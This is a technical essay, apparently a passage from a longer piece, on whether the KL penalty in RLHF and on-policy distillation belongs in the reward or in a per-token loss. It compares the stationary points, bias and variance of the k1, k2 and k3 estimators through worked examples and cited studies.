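They call this "future agreement bias". The future-KL term is a bias if the goal is to match the reference one token at a time, but the gradient of the sequence-level KL is correct only if the term is included. Yao and colleagues want to restore the same term that Strauss and colleagues warn about.

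### When a $k_2$ loss equals a $k_1$ reward

*Rethinking KL Regularization in RLHF* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) proves that "$k_1$ in reward" and "$k_2$ as loss" have the same gradient when the samples come from the current policy, which seems to contradict the results above. If this held for per-token losses, placement would not matter as long as the programmer used $k_2$ for the loss.

The paper treats the whole response as a single action and works with the joint probability $\pi(y\mid x)$, as a footnote explains. Its $k_1$ reward is therefore the total log-ratio $D(y)$, which multiplies the score of the whole response. Its $k_2$ loss is half the square of the same total, so its gradient is also $D(y)$ times the score of the whole response. The theorem is correct, and both sides of it contain the future-KL term. A reward that penalized each token only for its own log-ratio would instead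 match a per-token $k_2$ loss, and both would lack that term.

A per-token $k_2$ loss squares each log-ratio separately, so it gives only the local gradient. For the four-token response with $R=1$ and $\beta=0.1$, the weights on the scores are as follows.

| Version | Token 1 | Token 2 | Token 3 | Token 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $k_1$ in the reward, whole-response total | 0.92 | 0.92 | 0.92 | 0.92 |
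| $k_2$ loss on the whole response | 0.92 | 0.92 | 0.92 | 0.92 |
| $k_1$ in the reward, return-to-go | 0.92 | 0.93 | 0.93 | 1.01 |
| $k_2$ loss on each token | 0.99 | 1.00 | 0.92 | 1.01 |

The first three rows give different gradients on this sample but have the same expected gradient, because they differ only in the log-ratios that precede a token. The fourth row has a different expected gradient. At the first token of the two-token example, its penalty gradient is 0, while the others give 0.5.

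The equivalence therefore carries over to per-token losses only when every response is one token long or when the later divergence does not depend on the choice of token. This matters when applying the paper's advice, because the paper presents PPO as the standard example of a $k_1$ reward and GRPO as the standard example of a $k_3$ loss. GRPO computes its loss token by token, so replacing $k_3$ with $k_2$ corrects the local gradient but does not reproduce PPO's penalty.

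## Where each placement converges, and when the two agree

Training settles at a stationary point, a policy at which the expected update is zero. The two placements have different expected updates, so they can settle at different policies even with the same reward, reference and $\beta$.

To find these policies exactly, we assume that the policy has a separate logit for every token at every prefix, so it can represent any combination of next-token distributions. We also assume that the reference gives every token positive probability, that responses have a maximum length, and that the loss term is gradient-correct, meaning that its average gradient at each prefix is that of the next-token reverse KL. Both a $k_2$ loss on each token and an exact KL over the vocabulary satisfy the last assumption.

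### The stationary condition

At a prefix $s$, let $q(s,v)$ be the expected terminal reward if the policy writes token $v$ and then carries on as usual, and let $F(s,v)$ be the expected sum of the later log-ratios. For both placements, the expected update to the logit of $v$ is

$$d(s)\,\pi(v\mid s)\Big[w(s,v)-\beta\log\frac{\pi(v\mid s)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(v\mid s)}-c(s)\Big],$$

where $d(s)$ is the probability of reaching the prefix and $c(s)$ is the policy's average of the other two terms in the bracket. With the KL in the reward, $w=q-\beta F$. With a loss term, $w=q$. The update is zero for every token only if

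$$\pi(v\mid s)\ \propto\ \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(v\mid s)\,e^{w(s,v)/\beta}.$$

This answer is still implicit, because $w$ depends on what the policy does after $v$. At the last position nothing follows, so $w$ is the reward $R$. If we solve the last position first and work backwards, we already know the required $w$ at each step. Each placement therefore has exactly one stationary point at which every token has positive probability.

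### KL in the reward gives the soft value

Carrying out the backward calculation with $w=q-\beta F$ gives a quantity called the soft value. It equals $R$ for a complete response, and for any shorter prefix it is

$$V(s)=\beta\log\sum_v\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(v\mid s)\,e^{V(s,v)/\beta},$$

where $V(s,v)$ is the soft value after appending $v$. The stationary policy is

$$\pi^*(v\mid s)=\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(v\mid s)\,e^{(V(s,v)-V(s))/\beta}.$$

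The soft value of a prefix is the maximum, over all policies, of the expected future reward minus $\beta$ times the future KL. Because it already subtracts the future KL, a token that leads to a high reward has a lower soft value if the policy must move far from the reference to get that reward.

*Equivalence Between Policy Gradients and Soft Q-Learning* (Schulman, Chen and Abbeel, 2017) sets out this theory for general reinforcement learning. Its action value subtracts the KL at every later step but not at the current step, where the KL does not depend on the chosen action. *KL-Regularised Q-Learning* (Brown, Wells and colleagues, 2025) applies the same definitions to language models, with tokens as actions.

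Multiplying the next-token probabilities along a response cancels all the intermediate soft values and leaves

$$\pi^*(y\mid x)=\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)\,e^{(R-V(x))/\beta}.$$

This is also the optimum for a policy that chooses the whole response in a single action, so nothing is lost by working token by token. Schulman and colleagues also rewrite the objective of a single choice as its best value minus a penalty for missing the optimum. For whole responses the identity is

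$$J(\pi)=V(x)-\beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\Vert\pi^*),$$

which makes it easy to measure how much any other policy gives up.

### A loss term gives the plain expected reward

With a loss term, the same backward calculation uses the expected reward under the policy's own continuation, with nothing subtracted:

$$\pi_{\mathrm{loss}}(v\mid s)\ \propto\ \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(v\mid s)\,e^{q(s,v)/\beta}.$$

The policy still appears on both sides of the equation, because $q$ depends on it. The KL penalty at later positions is not included in $q$ and affects it only indirectly, by changing which tokens the policy will write there and therefore the expected reward.

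This result predates language-model training. O'Donoghue, Munos and colleagues (2016), in *Combining policy gradient and Q-learning*, studied the common practice of adding an entropy bonus to a policy-gradient update. The bonus rewards the policy for spreading its probability over many actions, and it equals a KL penalty towards the uniform distribution up to a constant. Their update multiplies each score by the plain action value and adds the gradient of the entropy at each visited state, so it has the structure of a loss term. At its fixed point,

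$$\pi(a\mid s)=e^{A^\pi(s,a)/\alpha-H^\pi(s)},$$

where $A^\pi$ is the policy's own plain advantage, $H^\pi$ its entropy and $\alpha$ the size of the bonus. They remark that many of their results carry over to a KL penalty with minor changes. Here the change is to multiply by the reference and replace $-H^\pi(s)$ with the next-token KL at $s$.

Other work from the same period included the regulariser in the values. *A unified view of entropy-regularized Markov decision processes* (2017) subtracts the log-ratio to a baseline policy at every step in its Bellman operators, which relate the value of a state to the values of its successors. *A short variational proof of equivalence between policy gradients and soft Q* (2017) identifies this recursive treatment as the key development of those years and contrasts it with "naively regularizing one-step policies".

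*Beyond expected value* (2025) gives a general scheme that shows where the two placements differ. It alternates between a greedy step, which picks the policy that maximises value minus a penalty, and an evaluation step, which computes that policy's values with the penalty included. KL in the reward regularises both steps, whereas a KL loss term regularises only the greedy step. *Fast Regularized Policy Mirror Descent with One-Step TD Updates* (2026) cites Geist and colleagues (2019) and an earlier textbook by Puterman to support the claim that an optimal policy exists when evaluation is regularised too.

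A separate KL term in the loss is harmless if the advantages subtract the later KL. Brown and colleagues derive a PPO-like objective of this kind. It has the next-token KL as its own term, and the advantages that multiply the policy ratio include the KL at later prefixes but not at the current one. Together, the two parts give the full gradient, and the objective has the soft optimum.

The local gradient is not the gradient of any objective, so training with a loss term might not converge. For a policy with separate logits for each prefix, it does converge near the stationary point. Earlier choices change how often the policy visits a later prefix, which affects the speed of learning there but not the target. The last position can therefore converge first, and each earlier position has a fixed target once the positions after it have converged.

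### A worked example

Let $\beta=1$, and suppose the first token is A or B, each with reference probability 0.5. After A, the reward is 3 whatever follows. After B, the second token is either X, with reference probability 0.1 and reward $\ln 81 \approx 4.39$, or Y, with reference probability 0.9 and reward 0.

The second token is the last, so both placements have the same effect on it. After B, X has weight $0.1\times81=8.1$ and Y has weight 0.9, which gives X a probability of 0.9. Raising X's probability from 0.1 to 0.9 gives a KL of 1.76.

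The placements give B different values. The expected reward after B is $0.9\times4.39=3.96$, which is more than the 3 available after A. The soft value after B is that reward minus the KL of 1.76, or $\ln 9=2.20$, which is less than 3.

| | KL in the reward | KL loss term |
|---|---|---|
| Value of A | 3 | 3 |
| Value of B | 2.20 | 3.96 |
| Probability of B | 0.31 | 0.72 |
| Expected reward | 3.30 | 3.69 |
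| Sequence-level KL | 0.62 | 1.37 |
| Objective | 2.68 | 2.32 |

The loss term earns more reward but pays more than twice the KL, so the objective ends 0.36 lower.

With the KL in the loss, the expected reward is 3.69 at a sequence-level KL of 1.37. Putting the KL in the reward with $\beta$ at about 0.52 gives the same sequence-level KL but an expected reward of 3.82. The loss term therefore doesn't simply act like a smaller $\beta$, since it earns less reward for the same divergence.

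The two updates can also point in opposite directions. Suppose the second token has reached its target, with X at 0.9, while B still has its reference probability of 0.5, so the local KL gradient at the first token is zero. With a loss term, the gradient of the training signal on B's logit is $0.25\times(3.96-3)=+0.24$. With the KL in the reward, it is $0.25\times(2.20-3)=-0.20$. The objective starts at 2.60. Putting the KL in the reward raises it to 2.68, while the loss term makes B more common and lowers the objective to 2.32.

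A $k_3$ loss, which is not gradient-correct, converges to yet another point. Tang and Munos show that, for a single choice with reward $r$, this point is $\beta\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}/(c-r)$, where the constant $c$ makes the probabilities sum to one. In their simulation of such a choice, the policy trained with $k_3$ approached this distribution and stalled at a distance from the intended optimum, while the policy trained with the correct gradient got closer to the optimum as the sample size grew. Applied token by token to the example above, the formula gives X a probability of 0.80 after B, and B a probability of 0.62. Since X is the last token, its lower probability is due to the estimator alone.

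### Equal future divergence

The two stationary policies are identical at every prefix if and only if, under $\pi^*$, the expected future KL at each prefix does not depend on the next token. This is because the two updates at $\pi^*$ differ only by the future-KL term, which is zero at a prefix exactly when the condition holds there.

One-token responses satisfy the condition trivially, as Yao and colleagues note for bandit problems, where each episode is one action. In longer responses, a token at the maximum length also has no later tokens, so the two placements always agree on the distribution at that position. They may disagree on a token that ends the response early, because other tokens at that prefix would continue the response and incur more KL.

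The future KL in the example becomes equal for A and B if A also leads to a choice between two tokens, with reference probabilities 0.1 and 0.9 and rewards $1+\ln81$ and 1. The future KL is then 1.76 after either first token. The soft values are 3.20 after A and 2.20 after B, and the expected rewards are 4.96 and 3.96. A's lead over B is 1 in both cases, so both placements give B a probability of 0.27.

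### Very large and very small penalties

When $\beta$ is large compared with the spread of rewards, both policies stay close to the reference and almost coincide. Let $m$ and $\sigma^2$ be the mean and variance of the reward after a given token if the reference writes the rest. Expanding the exponents in powers of $1/\beta$ gives

$$\frac{V}{\beta}=\frac{m}{\beta}+\frac{\sigma^2}{2\beta^2}+\cdots,\qquad \frac{q}{\beta}=\frac{m}{\beta}+\frac{\sigma^2}{\beta^2}+\cdots.$$

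The second-order term in $q$ is twice as large because tilting the continuation towards high rewards raises the mean reward by $\sigma^2/\beta$, and the KL penalty offsets half of that gain. The placements therefore agree to first order. At the next order, the gap in a token's exponent is $\sigma^2/2\beta^2$, and the gap in the log-odds of two tokens is the difference between their values of $\sigma^2/2\beta^2$. For a reward of 0 or 1, the variance is at most one quarter, so this estimate is at most $1/8\beta^2$.

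At the other extreme, as $\beta$ tends to zero, both placements converge on the response with the highest reward, provided each prefix has a single best token. The soft value tends to the best reward still reachable, and so does the plain expected reward, because a nearly unpenalized policy obtains that reward almost every time. O'Donoghue and colleagues prove the related result that, for small entropy bonuses, the values implied by the fixed point nearly satisfy the Bellman equation for the optimal policy.

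In the example with A and B, the disagreement is greatest at intermediate penalties.

| $\beta$ | Probability of B, KL in the reward | Probability of B, loss term | Objective given up by the loss term |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.439 | 0.441 | 0.0001 |
| 2 | 0.287 | 0.401 | 0.060 |
| 1 | 0.309 | 0.722 | 0.359 |
| 0.5 | 0.620 | 0.941 | 0.142 |
| 0.25 | 0.964 | 0.996 | 0.006 |

The two placements stop agreeing at small $\beta$ when responses tie for the highest reward, which is common when a checker marks answers right or wrong. Suppose the reference chooses A or B with equal probability, then answers correctly 90 per cent of the time after A and 10 per cent of the time after B. A correct answer earns 1 and a wrong one earns 0. With $\beta=0.1$, both trained policies answer correctly almost every time after either token. Expected rewards after A and B are therefore nearly equal, and with the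 KL as a loss term, the probability of B stays at 0.499. With the KL in the reward, it falls to 0.10, because the reward then also counts the much larger departure from the reference needed to be reliably correct after B.

As $\beta$ shrinks further, the policy trained with KL in the reward approaches the reference's distribution over correct responses, of which only one in ten begins with B. The policy trained with the loss term approaches one that follows the reference among all tokens from which a correct answer is still possible, however unlikely the reference was to find it. Both limiting policies are always correct, but the first has a sequence-level KL of 0.69 and the second 1.20. Someone who wants the least drift for a given accuracy should prefer the first, though the second has the advantage of preserving unusual openings.

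Group normalisation, GRPO's way of scaling rewards, brings training closer to this regime as the success rate rises. Yao and colleagues show that, with large groups and rewards of 0 or 1, training with this normalisation follows the gradient of $2\arcsin\sqrt P$, where $P$ is the success rate on the prompt. The slope of this function is $1/\sqrt{P(1-P)}$, so if the penalty stays outside the normalisation, the stationary conditions above hold with $\beta$ replaced by $\beta\sqrt{P(1-P)}$. At a success rate of 99 per cent, that is about a tenth of the nominal $\beta$. This scaling is only an approximation near the limit, because real groups are small and a group whose answers are all correct gives no task gradient.

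Nicolicioiu, Pezeshki and Courville (2026) remark in *On-Policy Self-Distillation with Sampled Demonstrations Reduces Output Diversity* that developers rarely train models to convergence. When training stops before convergence, a stationary point indicates which way a placement pushes the policy rather than where the policy will end up.

### A reference that moves with the policy

Some recipes update the reference during training, either by periodically resetting it to the current policy or by using a slowly updated average of the policy's parameters, as in the EMA anchor of Zhang and Ba. If the policy and such a reference converge to the same distribution, every log-ratio is zero, so the local KL gradient and the future-KL term both vanish. The only remaining condition is that the gradient of the expected reward is zero. Both placements therefore have the same stationary points as training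 without a penalty.

Two placements with the same stationary points can still converge to different ones, because many policies may earn the maximum reward. To see how much the path matters, suppose the trainer resets the reference to the current policy each time it reaches its stationary point. With the KL in the reward, $k$ such rounds multiply the original reference by $e^{kR/\beta}$, as would one round with a penalty coefficient of $\beta/k$.

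Each round with a KL loss term departs by order $1/\beta^2$ from the path taken with the KL in the reward. The number of rounds needed to reach a given total tilt is proportional to $\beta$, so the accumulated departure shrinks like $1/\beta$. The two placements therefore follow nearly the same path when $\beta$ is large and training runs for proportionally many rounds.

The right-or-wrong example shows that the policy change in each round need not be especially small. With $\beta=1$ and repeated resets, the loss term lowers B from 0.5 to 0.14, while putting the KL in the reward lowers it to 0.10. With a frozen reference and a small $\beta$, the loss term left B at almost 0.5.

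### No task reward, and what the policy cannot match

If there is no task reward, or if every response earns the same reward, both placements converge to the reference. The plain expected reward and the soft value are then constant across tokens, so neither tilts the distribution. This is usually the case in distillation from one teacher, so an unrestricted student converges to the same distribution under either placement.

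The routes differ, however, and the shared destination depends on the policy being able to remove all of the later divergence.

A policy with limited capacity may be unable to match the reference at every token. Take the earlier two-token example without a reward, and suppose the policy cannot change what it writes after B, so the KL there stays at 2. A loss term leaves the probability of B at 50 per cent, for a sequence-level KL of 1. With the KL in the reward, the probability of B settles at 12 per cent and the sequence-level KL is 0.57.

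Shared parameters can have the same effect even when nothing is frozen. Suppose the reference chooses A or B with equal probability, then writes X with probability 0.9 after A and 0.1 after B. The policy can set the probability of B freely but must use the same probability of X after both tokens. With the KL as a loss term, training settles with both probabilities at 0.5, where the sequence-level KL is 0.511. The sequence-level gradient is also zero there, but the point is a saddle. With the KL in the reward, a slight disturbance therefore moves training away from it, to B at 0.25 and X at 0.75 or to the mirror image of that policy, where the KL is 0.498. The policy then chooses one first token more often and imitates the reference better after that token.

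The saving in this case is small, and its size in a large network has to be measured. For policies with shared parameters, O'Donoghue and colleagues point out that the fixed-point formula is unlikely to hold exactly. No small change in the parameters can reduce the remaining error, but a flexible enough model may satisfy the formula approximately.

### Several teachers at once

Unlimited capacity does not help if there is more than one distribution to match. Suppose that a student minimises a weighted average of its reverse KLs to several teachers $p_i$, with positive weights $\omega_i$ that sum to one. At a single prefix, define

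$$g(v\mid s)=\prod_i p_i(v\mid s)^{\omega_i},\qquad Z(s)=\sum_v g(v\mid s).$$

Here $g/Z$ is the normalised geometric mean of the teachers. Expanding the logarithms gives

$$\sum_i\omega_i\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\Vert p_i)=\mathrm{KL}(\pi\Vert g/Z)-\log Z(s).$$

The first term on the right is zero when the student's next-token distribution equals the normalized geometric mean, $g/Z$. The second is zero where the teachers agree and positive where they differ. It doesn't depend on what the student does at that prefix, so the student can reduce its contribution only by visiting the prefix less often. A per-token loss gives no credit for doing that, so a student trained on it converges to $g/Z$ at every prefix.

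The September 2026 theorem of Di, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Off- vs On-Policy Distillation*, gives the optimum for whole responses. Their continuation factor $C$ equals 1 at the end of a response, and for any shorter prefix it satisfies

$$C(s)=\sum_v g(v\mid s)\,C(s,v),\qquad \pi^*(v\mid s)=\frac{g(v\mid s)\,C(s,v)}{C(s)}.$$

The factor is the exponential of a soft value in which $\log Z$ acts as a reward at each prefix. It favours tokens after which the teachers will agree.

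Teachers can agree without being right, as the paper's example with a two-token vocabulary shows. One teacher, an expert with weight 0.9, picks the correct first token, a, with probability 0.99. After a, it continues to choose a with probability 0.99 at each step. After b, it gives each token probability one half. A second teacher, with weight 0.1, gives each token probability one half everywhere. The teachers therefore disagree slightly at every step after a but agree perfectly after b, the wrong first token.

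The local geometric mean gives the correct first token, *a*, a probability of 0.984 for responses of any length. In the whole-response optimum, each further step after *a* adds 0.062 to the penalty on choosing *a*. The probability of *a* falls to 0.85 for 40-token responses, and *b* is the more likely first token from 68 tokens onwards. Di and colleagues prove that such a reversal can occur however small the second teacher's weight is, if the response is long enough.

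They suggest this may explain why on-policy distillation is fragile on long responses. The explanation can apply only where the training gradient includes the future-KL term, since a per-token loss would keep the correct token at 0.984. Di and colleagues treat the reference as one more teacher, so ordinary distillation with a penalty towards the student's starting point is also a case of this kind.

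Nicolicioiu and colleagues reach the local version from a different problem, in which a model acts as its own teacher after reading a correct solution to the question. Each sampled solution produces a slightly different teacher, so the student again has several teachers at once. They derive one optimum for whole responses and another for single tokens, and the single-token optimum has no continuation factor. The two derivations follow the same steps, but multiplying the token-level optima together does not in general give the whole-response optimum, because each prefix has its own normalising constant. They call the token-level teacher "myopic" because it guides the next token without accounting for how that token relates to later ones.

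## Noise: what the variance bounds and small-model tests show

When the KL is in the reward, the expected update is the true gradient of the objective. But the optimiser uses an average over a limited number of sampled responses, and the future-KL term makes that average much noisier. An estimator that omits the term can therefore train better than one that includes it, at least when samples are scarce.

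### Why a biased gradient can train better

Suppose the true gradient is $h$, and an optimiser takes steps of size $\eta$ along a random estimate with mean $m$ and total variance $v$. If the curvature of the loss is at most $L$, each step reduces the loss on average by at least

$$\eta\,h\cdot m-\tfrac12L\eta^2\big(\lVert m\rVert^2+v\big).$$

The variance is absent from the first term because random errors in direction cancel on average. It appears in the second because the loss is curved, so an error to either side costs something. With the best step size, the guaranteed reduction is

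$$\frac{(h\cdot m)^2}{2L\,(\lVert m\rVert^2+v)}.$$

For example, let the true gradient have length 1. An unbiased estimate with a variance of 9 guarantees a reduction of $0.05/L$. A biased estimate with half the length, a variance of 0.25 and $h\cdot m=0.4$ guarantees $0.16/L$, about three times as much. With 100 times as many responses per step, both variances fall by a factor of 100, and the unbiased estimate guarantees the larger reduction, $0.46/L$ compared with $0.32/L$.

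Tang and Munos found the same trade-off when estimating the value of a divergence. With few samples, the biased $k_2$ had a smaller squared error than $k_1$, but with many samples its error levelled off while $k_1$'s kept falling.

If $h\cdot m$ is negative, lower variance only makes the policy move more steadily in the wrong direction. This can happen with a KL loss term, as in the earlier example, where the loss term made B more common while the true gradient made it rarer.

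### The worst-case bounds

In *Revisiting On-Policy Distillation*, Fu, Huang and colleagues (2026) compare the noise of the two estimators, with a student as the policy and its teacher as the reference. They assume that every log-ratio is at most $B$ in absolute value and that every score vector has norm at most $S$.

The local estimator, $\sum_t\delta_t g_t$, adds up $T$ products, each of length at most $BS$. Its length is therefore at most $TBS$. A variance cannot exceed the mean squared length, so

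$$\mathrm{Var}\Big(\sum_t\delta_t g_t\Big)\le T^2B^2S^2.$$

The sequence-level estimator multiplies the total log-ratio, which is at most $TB$, by the summed scores, whose length is at most $TS$. The product has length at most $T^2BS$, which gives

$$\mathrm{Var}\Big(\sum_j\delta_j\sum_t g_t\Big)\le T^4B^2S^2.$$

Doubling the length of a response thus raises the first bound fourfold and the second sixteenfold.

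The second bound covers all $T^2$ products, including those that pair a score with an earlier log-ratio, and uses no baseline. Using the return-to-go instead keeps only $T(T+1)/2$ of them, which lowers the bound by a factor of about four but does not change the power of $T$. The constant $B$ may also be very large, since a log-ratio can grow without limit as the reference's probability for the sampled token approaches zero.

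Both results are upper bounds, and a smaller upper bound does not prove a smaller variance. Reaching the $T^4$ bound would require every log-ratio in a response to have the maximum size and the same sign, and every score to point in the same direction. But scores average to zero at each prefix, so they largely cancel over a long response.

In a more typical case, the log-ratios are independent of one another and of the scores, with mean $\mu$ and standard deviation $\sigma$. If every score has length $S$, the variance of the local estimator is about $\sigma^2TS^2$. The variance of the return-to-go estimator is about $\tfrac12\sigma^2T^2S^2$ with an exact baseline. Omitting the baseline adds $\tfrac13\mu^2T^3S^2$, because the mean of the return then also multiplies each score. With a good baseline, the return-to-go estimator therefore has about $T/2$ times the variance of the local one, whereas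 the ratio of the worst-case bounds is $T^2$. For 1,000 tokens, these ratios are 500 and one million.

### Signal and noise near the reference

How much the noise matters depends on the size of the signal, and near the reference the signal in the future-KL term is weak. At any fixed prefix, $e^{-\delta}$ is the ratio of the reference's probability to the policy's, and its average over the policy's tokens is 1. Expanding the exponential gives

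$$1-\mathbb{E}[\delta]+\tfrac12\mathbb{E}[\delta^2]-\cdots=1,\qquad\text{so}\qquad \mathbb{E}[\delta]\approx\tfrac12\mathbb{E}[\delta^2].$$

If the log-ratios at a prefix are typically of size $\varepsilon$, the next-token KL there is about $\varepsilon^2/2$. The sum of later log-ratios therefore has a mean of order $\varepsilon^2$ but random fluctuations of order $\varepsilon$. In the local KL gradient, the signal and the noise are both of order $\varepsilon$, so they shrink together as the policy approaches the reference.

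Suppose the log-ratios are independent and have a standard deviation of 0.1. Each then has a mean of 0.005, so the sum over 1,000 later tokens has a mean of 5 and a standard deviation of $0.1\times\sqrt{1000}$, or about 3.2. This estimate of the noise doesn't rely heavily on independence. The difference between a log-ratio and the next-token KL at its prefix averages to zero whatever came before, so these differences are uncorrelated even in ordinary text, where tokens depend on one another.

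Only differences in the expected later divergence between candidate next tokens affect the gradient, because a constant such as the overall mean of 5 drops out. Suppose the next token is A or B, each with probability one half, and the expected later divergence is 4.75 after A and 5.25 after B. The future-KL term then contributes $0.25\times0.5=0.125$ to the gradient for the logit of B. Even with an exact baseline, an estimate of this contribution from one response has a standard deviation of about $0.5\times3.2=1.6$. It takes about 160 responses through the same prefix to reduce the standard error to 0.125, the size of the contribution itself.

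Halving the deviation from the reference halves the noise but cuts the signal to a quarter, so the number of responses rises to 640.

But the omitted signal is not necessarily small. If the policy's log-ratios are about −0.1 for A and 0.1 for B, the local KL gradient for the logit of B is $0.25\times0.2=0.05$, while the future-KL term is 0.125. The future-KL term is larger because it adds up small divergences over many later tokens. If the typical log-ratio falls to 0.01, the future-KL term falls to 0.00125, a quarter of the local gradient of 0.005.

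Training runs rarely include 160 responses that share a prefix. Fu and colleagues, for instance, sample eight per prompt in their large-model runs, and these usually diverge after the first few tokens. A network can still pool evidence from similar prefixes because it uses the same parameters for all of them. Small steps also average the noise over many batches, but they do not average away the bias of the local gradient. The case for omitting the future-KL term is therefore strongest when training is short, batches are small and the policy stays near the reference.

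### The discount factor as a dial

There are compromises between no future credit and full future credit. Fu and colleagues discount each later log-ratio by its distance from the token:

$$\hat g_\gamma=\sum_{t=1}^{T}g_t\sum_{j\ge t}\gamma^{\,j-t}\delta_j,\qquad 0\le\gamma\le1.$$

Setting $\gamma=0$ gives the local estimator, and $\gamma=1$ gives the return-to-go estimator. Intermediate values extend credit over roughly $1/(1-\gamma)$ tokens. With $\gamma=0.99$, the standard deviation of the weighted sum in the example falls from 3.2 to 0.7.

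Discounting also shrinks the signal, so whether it helps depends on how long a token's effect lasts. If the extra divergence after B comes within the next 20 tokens, $\gamma=0.99$ keeps about 90 per cent of it, and the number of responses needed drops from 160 to 10. If the extra divergence is spread evenly over all 1,000 tokens, discounting removes 90 per cent of it, and the number rises to about 800. Zhang also notes that discounting changes the expected gradient in general, so more samples cannot correct the bias.

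Fu and colleagues tested five values of $\gamma$ on a small distillation problem in which a point moves along a line. At each step, the point's displacement is drawn from a normal distribution whose mean and standard deviation are set by the policy. One task is to move the point from +2 to −3, and the other is to move it from −2 to +3. They trained a teacher for each task with REINFORCE, then distilled both teachers into one student, alternating between the tasks. The student, a three-layer network with about 4,000 parameters, took the task, position and time as inputs.

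The small-model tests measured noise by splitting each batch of 64 trajectories into eight parts, computing the gradient of the output layer on each part, and averaging the squared distances from the mean gradient. Across three random seeds, this variance had large spikes early in training at all values of $\gamma$. Later, it was usually higher for larger $\gamma$, and in several runs it stayed one to several orders of magnitude higher at $\gamma = 0.75$ or $1$ than at smaller values.

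At $\gamma=0$, the student consistently moved towards the target in both tasks. At intermediate values, its paths were similar but more spread out. At $\gamma=1$, it often drifted away from the target direction and settled in a worse region.

This is direct evidence that the local gradient can train better than the full one, but weaker evidence that noise is the reason. Raising $\gamma$ adds terms to the expected gradient as well as to its fluctuations, so a larger raw variance need not mean a worse signal-to-noise ratio. Fu and colleagues call their measure a qualitative proxy. The student at $\gamma=1$ may also have settled in states where it already agreed with its teacher, since the future-KL term favours them. A baseline or a much larger batch would help to separate this explanation from noise, but the experiment includes neither. The second-order argument above also does not directly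 apply, because the student does not start near its teachers.

### Binary sequences with a known gradient

A smaller model allows a comparison with the exact gradient. Shah and colleagues used a policy and a reference that write sequences of zeros and ones. If $c_{t-1}$ is the number of ones so far, the probability $p_t$ of writing another satisfies

$$\operatorname{logit}p_t=a+b\,c_{t-1}.$$

The policy and the reference have different values of $a$ and $b$. Because the count carries over from one position to the next, an early token affects the divergence at later positions. In each of 200 trials, Shah and colleagues sampled 1,000 sequences from the policy and estimated the gradient of the sequence-level KL in four ways.

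Putting $k_1$ in the reward kept the bias low. Using $k_1$ as a loss gave relatively low variance but high bias, as expected from a gradient whose mean is zero. With $k_3$, both bias and variance were high whether it was in the reward or the loss, and the bias was highest when it was in the reward.

These comparisons change the estimator and the placement together. A $k_3$ loss has the wrong gradient at each prefix and also lacks future credit, so its total bias does not measure either fault separately. A $k_2$ loss would have isolated the missing credit, but Shah and colleagues left it out.

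A two-token example shows how the faults can combine. Let the policy have $a=b=0$, so each token is a one with probability one half, and let the reference have $a=0$ and $b=1$. The two models then differ only at the second token, and only when the first token is a one. The expected gradients with respect to $a$ are as follows.

| Penalty | Expected gradient | Bias |
|---|---|---|
| $k_1$ in the reward | −0.095 | 0 |
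| $k_2$ loss | −0.125 | −0.030 |
| $k_3$ loss | −0.116 | −0.021 |
| $k_1$ loss | 0 | +0.095 |
| $k_3$ in the reward | +0.021 | +0.116 |

The bias of the $k_2$ loss comes entirely from the missing future credit. The $k_3$ loss also omits this credit, but its error at the second token happens to offset part of the resulting bias, so its total bias is smaller. With $k_3$ in the reward, the gradient has the wrong sign.

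### Reducing the noise and keeping the term

The future-KL term belongs in the gradient, so it would be better to estimate it more accurately than to omit it. Tang and Munos recommend lowering the variance by dropping the log-ratios that precede each token, as do Shah and colleagues. Tang and Munos also describe a leave-one-out baseline for the total log-ratio, like the one RLOO uses for the reward.

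The table applies the independent model above to a 1,000-token response, with a mean log-ratio of 0.005, a standard deviation of 0.1 and scores of length 1.

| Weight on each score | Variance, no baseline | Variance, exact baseline |
|---|---|---|
| Total log-ratio of the response | 35,000 | 10,000 |
| Return-to-go | 13,300 | 5,000 |
| Own log-ratio only | 10 | 10 |

Dropping past terms and using a baseline each reduce the variance on their own. In this model, dropping past terms helps more for responses of up to about 600 tokens, and a baseline helps more for longer ones. A leave-one-out baseline from eight responses would give about 14 per cent more variance than an exact baseline, because the average of the other seven is noisy.

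Combining the return-to-go with a leave-one-out baseline is harder. The return-to-go needs a separate baseline at each position, but by then the other responses have different prefixes. Tang and Munos conclude that a useful token-level baseline is difficult to compute. When they tested the leave-one-out baseline on a single choice, it lowered the variance only marginally.

Even an exact baseline removes only what can be predicted from the prefix. In the example with A and B, it cuts the number of responses needed from 560 to 160, but the later log-ratios still have a standard deviation of 3.2.

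A learned critic can reduce the variance further in GAE with $\lambda$ below 1, where its predictions replace some of the sampled log-ratios. But the critic has to learn a difference of 0.5 between A and B from returns with a standard deviation of 3.2, which it can do only by generalising across many prefixes. Any error it makes biases the gradient. Setting $\lambda=1$ avoids that bias, as Zhang notes, but the critic then serves only as a baseline.

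### Exact next-token divergences

The first-order noise comes from sampling one token at each position, and one can remove it by summing over the vocabulary instead. Amini and colleagues replace each sampled log-ratio with the exact next-token KL at the prefix that the policy reached. Statisticians call this kind of replacement Rao–Blackwellisation. For a single response $y$, their gradient estimate is

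$$\sum_{t=1}^{T}\Big[\nabla_\theta K_\theta(s_t)+K_\theta(s_t)\sum_{i<t}g_i\Big],$$

where $K_\theta(s_t)$ is the next-token KL. The first part is the exact local gradient at each prefix, and the second is the future-KL term with the later log-ratios replaced by their averages. An exact KL loss term in ordinary training code computes only the first part.

Amini and colleagues prove that their estimate never has higher variance than the one that multiplies the total log-ratio by the summed scores. Their estimate also drops past terms, which accounts for part of this guaranteed improvement.

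Near the reference, the gain could be very large. If the next-token KLs in the example vary independently from prefix to prefix with a standard deviation of 0.005, equal to their mean, their sum over 1,000 tokens has a standard deviation of about 0.16 instead of 3.2. With an exact baseline, a single response then estimates the difference between A and B with an error smaller than the signal. Without a baseline, the sum's mean of 5 still multiplies each score, so about 400 responses are needed.

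The measured gains are smaller. Amini and colleagues compared estimates of the KL between a GPT-2 model fine-tuned to write positive film reviews and the model it started from. With one sample per prompt, exact next-token KLs lowered the standard deviation of the estimate from 0.16 to 0.11, which roughly halves the variance. The two models were far apart, with a KL of 6.76, so the divergence probably varied a lot between prefixes. Summing over the vocabulary cannot remove that variation, because the prefixes are still sampled.

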